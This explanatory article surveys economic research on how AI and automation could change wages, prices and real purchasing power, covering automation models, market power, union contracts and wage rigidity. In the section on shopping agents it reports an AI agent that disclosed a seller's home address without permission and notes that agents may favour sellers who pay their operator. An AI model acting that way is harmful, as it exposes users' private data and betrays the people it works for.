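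Society could also keep some jobs for people after machines become able to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce. Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. In the 20-year scenario, it starts holding automation back in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

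Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology improves faster and wages can rise even after a collapse. If production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as a mineral, wages eventually fall even if machines never become able to do all work. If that resource receives 10% of income and automation proceeds at the slow rate of 1% a year, wages peak after about ten years. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but did not combine them in one model.

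### Barnett's case for wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes up both forces and expects scarce resources to win in the end. Matthew Barnett wrote the essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Subsistence is the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Barnett writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where A is the level of technology, L labour, K capital and W land, and the exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds:

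wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

If AGI can replace a person in every job, running more copies of it raises L, just as adding workers would. Because a − 1 is negative, the wage then falls unless something else grows too. The table uses exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, chosen only to illustrate the formula.

| What grows | Effect on the wage |
|---|---|
| Labour ×100 | −84% |
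| Labour and capital ×100 | −37% |
| Labour and capital ×100, technology ×2 | +26% |
| Labour and capital ×1,000,000, technology ×2 | −50% |

The first row describes Barnett's short-run worry. The world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the things they work with. The next two rows show why he is not certain. AI could help build capital and speed up invention, and he thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

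He expects this to end because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, more AI and more capital have to share the same land and energy, and wages fall as they did when populations grew before the Industrial Revolution. Wages then could not stay below subsistence for long, since people who earned less died and labour became scarcer. With AI workers, wages could fall below that level, because the labour supply would keep growing as long as pay covered the cost of running an AI, which could be far below the cost of feeding a person.

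Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are personal guesses, which also allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and distrust of AI in management. His equation shows that such a fall is possible but gives little information about when it would happen. If land's exponent is small, as in the table, crowding is weak until AI has multiplied the workforce enormously, so a crash within 20 years would more likely come from a shortage of ordinary capital. Barnett also stresses that people might live well on other income even if their wages could not feed them.

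He rejects the idea that comparative advantage keeps wages above some minimum level. The principle shows that both sides gain from trade compared with not trading. It doesn't determine how much the weaker side earns, so people could have jobs that pay too little to buy food.

### Tabarrok's reply and the fate of horses

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok had made a historical version of Smith's argument in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025). He pointed out that over the past few centuries, population growth, transport and communications have exposed less skilled workers to competition from tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people, yet the less skilled workers' incomes have risen. Readers replied that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not enough pay to eat, and gave the example of horses, which machines replaced.

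*You are not a horse* (Albrecht 2026) reports that the number of American horses rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, and that farm horses and mules then fell to about 3 million by 1960. The growth before 1920 happened alongside the spread of railways and steam engines. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief warned that the same decline might happen to workers. *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that this looked plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but unemployment then came down and median real wages did not fall as he had feared. Leontief was wrong about his own time, but that is weak evidence about AGI, because the computers of the 1980s could not do most human work and demand for horses rose for 80 years before it collapsed.

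In *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok gives three ways people differ from horses. First, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything horses did, which made them nearly perfect substitutes, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task, so people can specialise. Second, unlike horses, people can use new tools such as tractors. Third, people own the AI and will spend some of the gains on things other people make, whereas little of the wealth from engines was spent on anything a horse could provide.

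The first reason is weaker than it looks. As Tabarrok concedes, people may produce more and still earn less if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises. Restrepo's model also counts against this reason in the long run. In it, too, AI's advantage varies between tasks, and workers specialise in whatever takes the most compute to replace. This raises their pay once, but after machines take part in all the bottleneck work, further AI no longer makes people more productive. The second reason depends on whether a person with a new tool adds anything to an AI with the same tool. One reader of the *What about the horses* discussion argued that they would not, because the money needed to support a person would buy a better AI system.

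Smith's own account of the horses fits Barnett's argument better than Tabarrok's. Smith writes that horses' food became cheaper, but keeping them also took city land for stables and people's time, both of which had more profitable uses. People would face similar competition if AI bid up the price of energy.

Tabarrok would worry most about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence that replace many workers but add little to invention or income. This would be so-so automation on a large scale.

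### Work that buyers want a person to do

Tabarrok's third reason applies however capable machines become, because for customers who want a human singer, nurse or priest, even a perfect robot is a different product. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the human is part of what people pay for.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would disappear only if no spending paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose AI does all the work in 85% of the economy, and 30% of spending on the rest still pays for human work. Labour then receives at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending. If workers receive about 60% today, the economy would have to become more than 13 times as large for their total real pay to stay the same. Albrecht thinks spending may well favour human work, since consumers have shifted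 their spending towards services as they have grown richer, and services pay a larger share of their revenue to workers than manufacturing does.

The economist Philip Trammell is more doubtful. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, he first gives the optimistic case in the form of a simple measure of people's satisfaction:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

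Suppose machine-made goods matter ten times as much to people as goods that need a human, but people tire of machine-made goods as they get more of them. If the amount of human-made goods stays at 1 while the amount of machine-made goods grows from 2 to 5 to 10, the share of spending that goes to human-made goods rises from 12% to 52% to 99%.

Trammell doubts that this will happen, because people will not tire of machine-made goods so easily if AI keeps inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half the American soda market in 1940 and has under 20% today, although the company could make as much or as little as it liked. Human services also take up time. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not want to spend an evening at a concert even if it is free. Musicians will also compete for rich people's money with other scarce things, such as natural beaches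 and historical artefacts.

This argument is about labour's share of income, which can fall even as real wages rise. Trammell writes that in the simplest models, real wages rise once machines can do everything, although he thinks they could also fall to zero. A singer whose customers are a thousand times richer may do very well on a tiny share of their spending, unless those customers spend so much on land that the singer cannot afford the rent.

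### When automation raises rents

The teacher's purchasing power collapsed because land kept its price while everything else became cheap. Land could also become more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when automation has this effect. People in the model buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. They split whatever they don't spend on the automated good between the other two in a fixed ratio. Total rent is then

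rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where M is the economy's other resources, q the price of the automated good, X the quantity people buy, and β/γ the strength of their desire for land compared with everything else.

Suppose M is 100, β/γ is 1 and people spend 40 on the automated good, so rent is 60. AI then halves the good's price. If people buy 50% more of it, they spend 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40. Rent therefore rises only if total spending on the automated good falls. Spending on food would probably fall, since few people would eat twice as much at half the price. Spending on AI services could rise if people keep finding new uses for them.

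Higher rents can use up much of the gain from cheaper goods. The worker with the 60% basket came out 14% ahead despite a pay cut, but that assumed the other 40% cost the same as before. If that 40% is all rent and rent rises by a sixth, as in the first case, the gain shrinks to 4%. Song leaves out wages and new construction, and housing costs depend heavily on how much people are allowed to build.

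The model also applies to compute. Even if the number of chips is fixed, better software can increase what each chip does until its owners can charge almost nothing for its use. Rents stay high only if buyers keep wanting more than AI can supply.

### When prices fall further than pay

For someone who competes directly with AI, the most an hour of work can buy is

real wage = (p × a) / (p × b + R)

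where p is the price of compute, a the compute that would replace the hour of work, b the compute it takes to make the basket, and R the cost of land and other things in the basket that AI cannot make. In the lesson example a is 0.2 hours of compute. If b is 0.1 hours and R is $100, a lesson buys exactly one basket when compute costs $1,000 an hour.

If R is close to zero, the price of compute cancels out and the pay for a lesson buys a/b = 2 baskets, whatever compute costs. Prices then fall further than pay if AI improves faster at making what workers buy than at doing what they do. If the compute needed for the basket falls by three-quarters and the compute needed for a lesson falls by half, the teacher can buy twice as much. If AI improves faster at teaching, the teacher can buy less, even while people in other trades can buy more.

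When R is large, cheap compute reduces what pay can buy. At $5 an hour, a lesson buys only about 1% of a basket, and further improvements in making goods would help little because nearly all of the remaining cost is land. The rent also has to fall, for example because more homes are built or because people spend more on AI-made goods and less on land. If compute instead stays scarce and its price rises, pay rises faster than the cost of the basket, as Smith expects.

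Workers can earn more than this limit while AI still cannot do their job, or if customers insist on a human. How long the first group stays above it depends on the race between automation and investment that Korinek and Suh describe. These workers' pay holds up if investment keeps pace, and drops suddenly if AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks first. The second group's pay depends on how much richer their customers become and how much of the extra money those customers spend on other people's work.

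## Bargaining power, market power and who keeps the savings

Most of the models so far, including Caselli and Manning's, assume perfect competition. Where competition is weaker, a firm that cuts its costs can lower its prices, raise its staff's pay or keep the savings as profit.

Suppose a product sells for $100. Making it takes $20 of materials and three hours of work at $20 an hour, which leaves $20 of profit. AI then cuts the work to two hours and saves $20. The table excludes the cost of the AI and assumes that workers buy only this product.

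| Who gets the $20 | Price | Hourly pay | Profit per unit | Mark-up | What an hour of work buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet (before AI) | $100 | $20 | $20 | 1.25 | starting point |
| Buyers | $80 | $20 | $20 | 1.33 | +25% |
| Workers | $100 | $30 | $20 | 1.25 | +50% |
| Owners | $100 | $20 | $40 | 1.67 | unchanged |
| Owners, who also cut pay by 10% | $100 | $18 | $44 | 1.79 | −10% |

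In the last two rows, the mark-up rises so much that the price doesn't fall, and workers can buy only as much as before, or less. The workers' row looks best for staff, but some of them may lose their jobs because each unit takes a third less work and there is no lower price to attract new customers.

American groceries and household goods came close to the "owners" row even before generative AI. *Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) covers 133 product categories, such as cereals and shampoo, from 2006 to 2019. It infers costs from prices and how strongly shoppers responded to them, assuming that firms maximise profit. Marginal costs fell by 2.1% a year, or about 24% in total, yet prices ended 2% higher after inflation. The gap between price and marginal cost grew from about 45% of the price to 60%. At those averages, shoppers paid $1.82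 for each $1 of marginal cost at the start and $2.50 at the end.

Shoppers, mainly those with higher incomes, still gained overall by the study's measure, but shoppers' gains from these products in 2019 would have been 18% larger if mark-ups had been at their 2006 levels. Other industries turned out differently. Döpper and colleagues cite research showing that carmakers' mark-ups fell between 1980 and 2018 because competition increased. In cement, new technology reduced costs and raised mark-ups, while prices changed little.

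Few firms so far say that AI has changed their prices, and most of those report increases. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 firms for the Banque de France in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*. Among firms using generative AI, 31% reported productivity gains, but only 1% said AI had lowered their prices and 4% said it had raised them. More firms also expected AI to raise their prices over the next three years than to lower them. At the European Central Bank, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that firms using AI heavily expected to raise prices by 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than firms not using it.

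These increases don't prove that owners are keeping the savings. Genre and Parpais suggest that firms may be recovering the cost of adopting AI or selling better products, as well as widening their margins. They expect competition to wear away the extra margin over the medium term where markets are competitive enough.

### Wage premiums and the threat to automate

Many people earn more than they could in their next best job. Economists call the difference a rent. It can come from a union contract, a licensing rule that keeps competitors out, or an employer who pays extra so that staff work hard and stay. Higher pay for rare skills or unpleasant work doesn't count as a rent.

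Where worker and firm bargain over the premium, a simple formula for the result is

wage = b + s × (m − b)

where b is what the worker could earn elsewhere, m the most the firm would pay before doing without the worker, and s the worker's share of the difference. If b is $20, an hour of the work is worth $40 to the firm and the two sides split the difference equally, the wage is $30. Now suppose a machine could do the same work for $26. The firm will no longer pay more than $26, so the wage drops to $23. The firm doesn't have to buy the machine, but the threat has to be credible. If the machine does the job badly, or would take years to install, m stays close to $40.

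*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) uses American survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each job. It finds that the threat of automation lowers wages even when firms do not adopt the technology, and also reduces the extra pay people get for experience in an occupation. The effect is larger where unions are stronger, perhaps because their members have larger wage premiums to lose.

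Leduc and Liu (2024) use a model of the business cycle to argue that the threat of automation grows in booms, when workers could otherwise push for higher pay. *Robots or Workers?*, an earlier version of the paper, used this to explain why American pay grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis even though unemployment became very low.

Firms also carry out the threat to automate, and they have the most reason to do so in jobs that pay a premium. Suppose a job pays $27 an hour, the worker could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine costs $25. The firm saves $2 an hour by automating, but the worker loses $7. The economy is $5 an hour worse off, because a $25 machine now replaces labour worth only $20 in its next best use. If the machine cost $18, the firm would save $9 and the economy would gain $2.

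Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, estimated how much this mattered in the United States from 1980 to 2016. They compared 500 groups of people, defined by education, gender, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. A group counted as more exposed to automation if more of its members did routine work in industries where robots, software and specialised machinery had reduced labour's share of income. For every additional 10% of its tasks that a group lost to automation, its average wage fell by about 20% relative to other groups.

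The pattern within groups suggests that lost premiums explain part of the fall in pay. For the same 10 points of lost tasks, pay fell by about 16% among a group's lower earners but by 25–30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo reason that the lower earners had no premium to lose. As a check, they tracked workers moving out of industries and occupations known for high premiums, such as those that workers rarely quit. They conclude that the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere, and that lost premiums account for a fifth of the exposed groups' relative wage decline.

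Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but 60–90% of that gain was lost as workers moved to jobs where they produced less. On balance, automation raised consumption by only 0.45–1.95%, and in the model average real wages rise by the same percentage. Caselli and Manning's theorem rules out a fall in the average wage under its assumptions, but with wage premiums the average can fall if automation saves firms little beyond the premium itself.

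The estimates rest on the assumption that firms automated only routine tasks, and at the same rate for every group within an industry. Today's AI also does non-routine work, so the estimates may not apply to it. The study treats premiums as fixed, which leaves out the pay that workers give up in negotiations to keep their jobs.

### Employers' power to set pay

An employer with few rivals for its workers can pay them less than they add to output. Economists call this power monopsony. Suppose a firm pays ten people $20 an hour and has to offer $21 to attract an eleventh. If everyone then gets $21, the eleventh worker costs the firm $31 an hour, because the other ten each get $1 more. The firm will not hire an eleventh worker who adds less than $31 an hour to output.

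Low pay therefore does little to protect workers from automation. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour is cheaper for this firm than an eleventh worker, even though the worker would accept $21. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that monopsony, like a wage premium, can lead firms to automate too much.

Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimated employers' power over wages in German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018. Workers received 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in at the average plant, and 89 cents at the median plant. Byambasuren also compared regions with more and fewer industrial robots, using data on robots in other rich European countries to filter out local causes. In parts of East Germany with weaker unions, exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers.

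This need not conflict with Arnoud's finding that the threat reduces pay more where unions are strong, because the two studies measure different things. A strong union may win a large pay premium and lose part of it to the threat, while its members still earn a larger share of what they produce than non-union workers. German unions also mostly negotiate for a whole industry and region, which makes it harder for one employer to use the threat.

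Evidence on whether firms share gains from AI with their staff is thin. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a Bank for International Settlements study of European firms, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% and that workers at these firms had so far received higher wages. ECB (2026) reported that heavy users of AI in its survey expected wages to rise by 0.6 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did, but Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in the same survey.

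Over longer periods, unions appear to have supported pay in jobs that machines can do. *Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD paper, estimates that if American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, pay in highly routine occupations might have kept up with pay in low-wage occupations until 2015 instead of falling behind. It also suggests that such gains increasingly reduce employment, because the occupations whose pay holds up account for a shrinking share of jobs.

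### Contracts that limit automation

Some unions try to avoid this trade-off by negotiating over machines as well as pay. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, did so after a three-day strike in October 2024. According to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract*, the union's contract runs until September 2030 and raises base pay from $39 to $63 an hour, which is about 8% a year.

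FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that the contract forbids employers to use AI or automation for clerical work. It also requires at least one union member for each of the large cranes that stack containers. The worker may operate the crane remotely but must oversee the whole process. The union can demand an audit of new technology, and an employer who breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* adds that employers still may not install equipment "devoid of human interaction", and that they must guarantee jobs where they automate part of the work.

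These terms take away the employers' threat, so for six years the union can bargain as if many of the machines did not exist. Few workers could demand this. Dockworkers can because a port strike quickly holds up cargo for thousands of other firms, and employers cannot move a harbour. The contract covers 24,000 people, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, and it does nothing for clerks elsewhere who do similar paperwork. It also cannot guarantee how much cargo the ports will handle, or what employers will offer in 2030, when the machines may be much better.

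On the West Coast, by contrast, the dockworkers' contract bars the union from interfering when employers introduce labour-saving devices, as the employers' association there, PMA (2025), points out. Unions more often negotiate over the consequences of automation than over whether it happens. Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune (2024) that unions have historically secured new jobs, severance pay or retraining for workers replaced by technology. Delay can still matter a great deal to people near the end of their careers. Automatic lifts became common only after about 50 years of resistance, including a 1945 strike that shut down New York City.

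### Market power among AI providers

A firm that uses AI may not keep the savings, because its AI supplier can charge for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that buys its AI from a single foreign supplier. In the model, the supplier charges as much as it can without making firms switch back to human workers.

A simplified example shows how market power in AI affects real wages. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and makes one unit of a product in that time, which sells for $20. AI takes over the work, and the displaced workers crowd into other trades, where pay falls to $15 an hour. If competition keeps the price of AI at $2 a unit, the price of the product falls 90%. If a monopolist controls the AI, it can charge almost $15 a unit, because hiring a person now costs $15. The price of the product then falls only about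 25%, the same percentage as pay.

If this product makes up half of the displaced worker's basket and other prices stay the same, the real wage rises by 36% when AI is cheap and falls by 14% when a monopolist supplies it. Athey and Scott Morton call the worst outcome "double harm", in which workers lose once when AI displaces them and again when its supplier raises the price. A slightly higher price for AI makes goods more expensive but does not bring the jobs back, because firms have already reorganised around AI.

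The AI supplier can charge for each use and for access. A high access fee keeps new firms out of the market, which leaves buyers with less choice. A regulator who caps only one fee may achieve little, because the supplier can raise the other. The economic model assumes that the fees leave the country, so the losses would be smaller where AI companies' profits circulate widely at home. Athey and Scott Morton expect competition from open models, which firms can run without paying the developer for each use, to limit what the leading providers charge.

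Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different conclusion about the workers whom AI replaces. In their model, those workers' pay follows the price of AI, as the teacher's did in the lesson example. A monopolist keeps that price high, which slows AI's spread, so the workers' real wages fall by less than under competition. But the economy also produces less, which leaves less to share with them through taxes.

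The two models differ mainly in how firms adopt AI. Jackson and Kanik let firms replace workers gradually, so a higher AI price saves some jobs. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, firms either switch completely or not at all. Expensive AI is therefore more likely to protect the jobs of people whose employers still choose between a person and a machine for each task. Once a firm has replaced a whole department, a higher AI price only raises costs for its customers.

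### Shopping agents and price competition

AI might also weaken sellers' power over prices. Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, argues that banks, insurers and phone companies profit from customers who find it too much trouble to switch. He calls these firms "inertial monopolies" and expects AI agents to compare offers, negotiate and change providers for their users (Pringle, 2026, *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*).

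The research on American consumer goods gives this argument some support. Döpper and colleagues found that mark-ups rose partly because shoppers had become less sensitive to prices, possibly because their time had become more valuable. Coupon use halved over the period, and time spent shopping for these goods fell by about 20%. An agent that searches while taking up almost none of the shopper's time could reverse this. If mark-ups on these goods returned from 2.5 to their 2006 level of 1.82, prices would fall by about 27% without any change in costs or pay.

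Siegel acknowledges that he made a similar prediction about the internet more than 25 years ago and that the results were mixed, he thinks because people still had to act on what they found. Agents can act for them, but not yet reliably. Pringle describes a case in Toronto in which Meta's agent, Muse, sold an item and gave the buyer the seller's home address without permission. An agent may also favour sellers who pay the company that runs it. Even a perfect agent can help only where a cheaper alternative exists, so it can help a customer leave an expensive insurer but cannot find a tenant a cheap flat in a city with too few homes. The gain from lower mark-ups is also limited, since prices cannot stay below costs for long.

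### When bargaining power protects real wages

Bargaining power helps workers most when their employer makes large profits and has no good machine to replace them. In the example at the start, staff who win the whole $20 saving can buy 50% more. Customers lose nothing if the owners would otherwise have kept the money. But if competition would have cut the price to $80, the raise deprives every other worker who buys the product of a 25% gain in purchasing power. If unions won such raises throughout the economy, they would partly be taking the money from one another's members.

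A union's power can also hurt the workers it is meant to protect. If a machine could do its members' work for $25 an hour, the union can accept a wage of $24 or use its power to keep the machine out, as the dockworkers did. If it does neither, its members lose their jobs and compete for work elsewhere, which lowers pay for workers who never had a union wage premium.

A union contract that sets pay in dollars becomes more valuable if prices fall. If the cost of living dropped by 10%, the dockworkers earning $63 an hour could buy 11% more, as long as the ports still needed as many hours of their work.

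## How quickly wages and prices change

Most employees have no contract like the dockworkers', but their employers still rarely cut the dollar amount of their pay. Economists call this downward wage rigidity. Firms cut prices much more readily. If AI lowers costs, people who keep their jobs could gain for several years because prices fall while their pay doesn't. But people whose work brings in less than they are paid may lose their jobs, even if a pay cut might have let them stay.

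### How often firms change prices

US government price collectors record the prices of the same products in the same shops month after month. Nakamura and Steinsson (2008), in *Five Facts about Prices*, used these records to measure how long prices last. Between 1998 and 2005, the regular price of a typical product had an 8.7% chance of changing in any given month. If f is that chance, the price lasts on average

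−1 / ln(1 − f)

months, which gives 11 months here. With temporary sales included, the figure drops below five months. But most prices return to their old level after a one-month sale, so sales pass on few lasting savings. For reasons like this, Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *Price Rigidity*, warn that the frequency of price changes can be a poor guide to how fast the overall price level moves.

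Petrol stations change their prices almost every month, while the price of processed food lasts about 9 months and the price of a typical service about 16. Some goods change price no faster than services do. Regular prices last about 16 months for household furnishings and more than two years for clothing, though shops hold frequent clothing sales and replace about a tenth of their clothing lines each month. The records leave out housing, so they don't show how often rents change.

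Services make up a growing share of what people buy. *The Role of Industrial Composition in Driving the Frequency of Price Change* estimates that the shift towards services lowered the typical monthly chance of a price change in the United States from 9.2% in 1947 to 6.9% in 2019. If AI makes goods cheap and people spend the savings on work that machines do badly, as Jones expects, more of what they buy will have prices that change less often.

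Firms change prices more often when their costs change a lot. *Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.* (Montag and Villar, 2026) found that the monthly chance of a price change rose from about 10% before the pandemic to just over 20% in early 2022, then fell to about 13% in 2024. *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge* (Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, 2026) found that the chance there rose from 8.2% before 2020 to 12% in 2022. By 2024, prices of food and other goods were changing at close to their normal rate again, but service firms reacted later and were still changing prices unusually often, which Gautier and colleagues connect with rising wages. They also found that the further a price is from the one that would suit the firm best, the more likely the firm is to change it.

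A large saving from AI should reach customers sooner than a small one. A firm whose costs fall by 2% may wait for its yearly price review, but a firm whose costs halve could lose many customers to cheaper rivals while it waits. However, the evidence for this comes from a period of rising costs, when a firm that delays raising its prices loses money on every sale. When costs fall, a firm with few rivals earns more by delaying a price cut.

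### How often employers change pay

*Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz, 2019) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for about 20 million American workers, to measure changes in base pay. Base pay is the hourly wage or contracted salary without bonuses or overtime. In an average year between 2008 and 2016, only 2.4% of workers who stayed with their employer took a cut in base pay, about a third had no change, and about two-thirds got a rise. Household surveys had suggested that cuts were more common, but people misreport their hours and earnings, which can make steady pay look like a cut.

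Employers might still pay new staff less. *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023) tests this by tracking the pay that the same workplace advertised for the same job, such as a barista at one Starbucks. The average pay of all new hires would be a poor test, because it can fall simply because firms are hiring more baristas and fewer bankers. Between 2010 and mid-2020, the advertised pay for a job typically changed once every five or six quarters, and it was four times as likely to rise as to fall. It rose strongly in states where unemployment was falling but did not fall where unemployment was rising.

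The table combines these results with the earlier figures for regular prices.

| | Typical time between changes | Share of changes that are cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol and other vehicle fuel | half a month | 47% |
| Processed food | 9 months | 35% |
| Services, excluding travel | 16 months | 21% |
| Advertised pay for the same job | 15–18 months | 20% |
| Base pay of people who stay in their job | 18 months | about 4% |

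Service prices and advertised pay look almost the same in both columns. Workers therefore can't count on services becoming cheaper before employers start offering lower pay. The price of goods and the pay of people already in a job differ much more, and these people gain the most if prices fall.

The figures for advertised pay are less certain than those for payrolls. Most employers don't advertise a wage, and Hazell and Taska's sample covers only 0.8% of American vacancies, although it resembles the whole workforce in most ways they could check. The only recession in their period was the one at the start of the pandemic. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found faster changes in job advertisements from 2018 to early 2026. Advertised pay changed about every nine months in the United States, every six in the Netherlands and every thirteen in Japan, and cuts were "fairly common".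 The surge in inflation during that period may explain part of the difference. Some of the changes in pay may also reflect changes in the job, because a firm that advertises for a data scientist in two successive quarters may want different skills each time.

### Why employers avoid pay cuts

The economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union officials, recruiters and others in the United States during the recession of the early 1990s to find out why employers avoid cutting pay. The managers mainly cited morale. They said that a pay cut angers everyone who stays, so some work less hard and the best may leave, while a layoff mostly hurts people who are no longer there. Managers also avoided hiring new people on lower pay, because the newcomers would soon learn that their colleagues earned more for the same work.

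A rival theory is that employers insure their existing staff against bad times by keeping their pay steady. New hires have no such insurance, so their starting pay should fall when unemployment is high. Hazell and Taska found no such fall in advertised pay. Grigsby and colleagues compared people who had moved to a new firm with similar people already working there, and found that the two groups' pay moved almost identically through the business cycle. Both results fit Bewley's account better than the insurance theory. This evidence is indirect because neither study measured morale, and union agreements and minimum wages also prevent some pay cuts.

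Employers cut pay more often in a crisis. During the recession that began in 2007, 6.6% of salaried workers who kept their jobs took a cut in base pay, compared with an average of 3.6% over the whole period. Firms that were losing staff were more likely to make cuts. The managers Bewley interviewed said that workers would accept a cut if they believed it would save their jobs. A firm that is making more money because of AI would find it hard to persuade its staff that a cut would do so.

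### How pay falls without a pay cut

Inflation lowers real wages without employers having to announce a pay cut. If prices rise by 2% a year and pay is frozen, a worker can buy 9% less after five years. Something similar has happened in Italy, where advertised pay rose about 10% less than prices between January 2021 and January 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

Most workers whose pay falls in dollars have changed jobs. In the ADP records, 38% of people who moved to a new employer took lower base pay, compared with 2.4% of those who stayed. Counting both groups, Grigsby and colleagues found that 9% of workers saw their base pay fall in a year. Some movers will have accepted less money for a job they preferred. But a worker whose job AI takes over also has to move, so the figure for stayers doesn't measure that worker's risk of a pay cut.

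Bonuses give employers more room to cut pay. When bonuses are included, the share of workers who stayed in their jobs but whose pay fell in a year rises from 2.4% to 16%. This matters mainly for the well paid, because bonuses are about 16% of earnings for people near the very top of the pay scale, about 3% in the middle, and close to nothing for the lowest-paid 40%.

Freelancers have the least protection from pay cuts, because they agree a new price for each job. A client who can get a rough translation from AI can offer a translator less for the next job, and the translator has no colleagues on the old rate who might complain. Payroll records don't cover freelancers, so the low figures for pay cuts leave out some of the people whose pay AI could affect soonest. Studies that follow one job title also miss cases where an employer abolishes a job and creates a new one with a different title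 and lower pay.

AI may itself make pay easier to change. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu 2026) discusses ways this could happen but does not measure them. Better recruiting and scheduling software could help pay respond faster to demand, and software that monitors performance could weaken workers' bargaining power. If more people worked project by project, more of them would be in the translator's position.

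### Five years of falling prices and frozen pay

In this example, a worker earns $30 an hour and brings in $34 an hour for the employer, after the cost of materials. Prices, including the firm's own, fall by 3% a year, while the worker's pay stays the same. The last two columns show what an hour of work brings in if the worker's output doesn't change, and if it grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Cost of the basket | What an hour's pay buys | Brought in per hour, same output | Brought in per hour, output +3% a year |
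|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | starting point | $34.00 | $34.00 |
| 1 | 97 | +3% | $32.98 | $33.97 |
| 2 | 94 | +6% | $31.99 | $33.94 |
| 3 | 91 | +10% | $31.03 | $33.91 |
| 4 | 89 | +13% | $30.10 | $33.88 |
| 5 | 86 | +16% | $29.20 | $33.85 |

After five years, the worker's pay buys 16% more. If output per hour has kept pace, the employer is hardly worse off and can keep paying the $30. If output hasn't changed, the cost of labour has risen by 16% relative to the value of what the worker produces. The employer earns almost nothing from this worker by the fourth year and loses money in the fifth. Restoring the original margin would require cutting the wage to about $25.80, which would buy no more than $30 did at the start.

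Few employers will impose a 14% pay cut, for the reasons managers gave Bewley. They are more likely to leave posts empty when people quit, and then to lay people off. Employers usually cut hiring first because an empty post upsets nobody on the staff. People looking for work are therefore hit hard, including young people trying to enter jobs that AI can do.

For workers as a group, the outcome depends on how many lose their jobs. If 100 people start out on the same pay and 10 of them lose their jobs and don't find new ones, the 90 still working can together buy 5% more than all 100 could before. If 20 lose their jobs, the remaining 80 can buy 7% less. The group breaks even if about 14 lose their jobs.

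Rigid pay also makes a fall in demand for workers affect jobs more than an equal rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Hazell and Taska (2020) put the pattern they had found in advertised pay into a standard model of hiring and unemployment. In the model, a fall in demand for workers raised unemployment by almost four times as much as an equal rise in demand lowered it. This is because much of the effect of a rise in demand is higher pay, as employers compete for staff, whereas pay stays up when demand falls and the number of jobs falls instead.

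### A productivity boom with a 2% inflation target

Prices falling by 3% a year would be very unusual today, because central banks try to prevent it. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank both aim for inflation of 2%. If AI pulled inflation below that, they would lower interest rates. Households and firms would borrow and spend more, employers would compete for workers, and wages and prices would rise until inflation was back at 2%.

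Cheaper AI-made goods would then make other things more expensive in money terms. If 30% of the basket gets 10% cheaper in a year, the other 70% has to rise in price by about 7% for the whole basket to rise by 2%. People would see haircuts and childcare getting more expensive and might conclude that AI had not made things cheaper overall. They would gain through pay that grew faster than prices.

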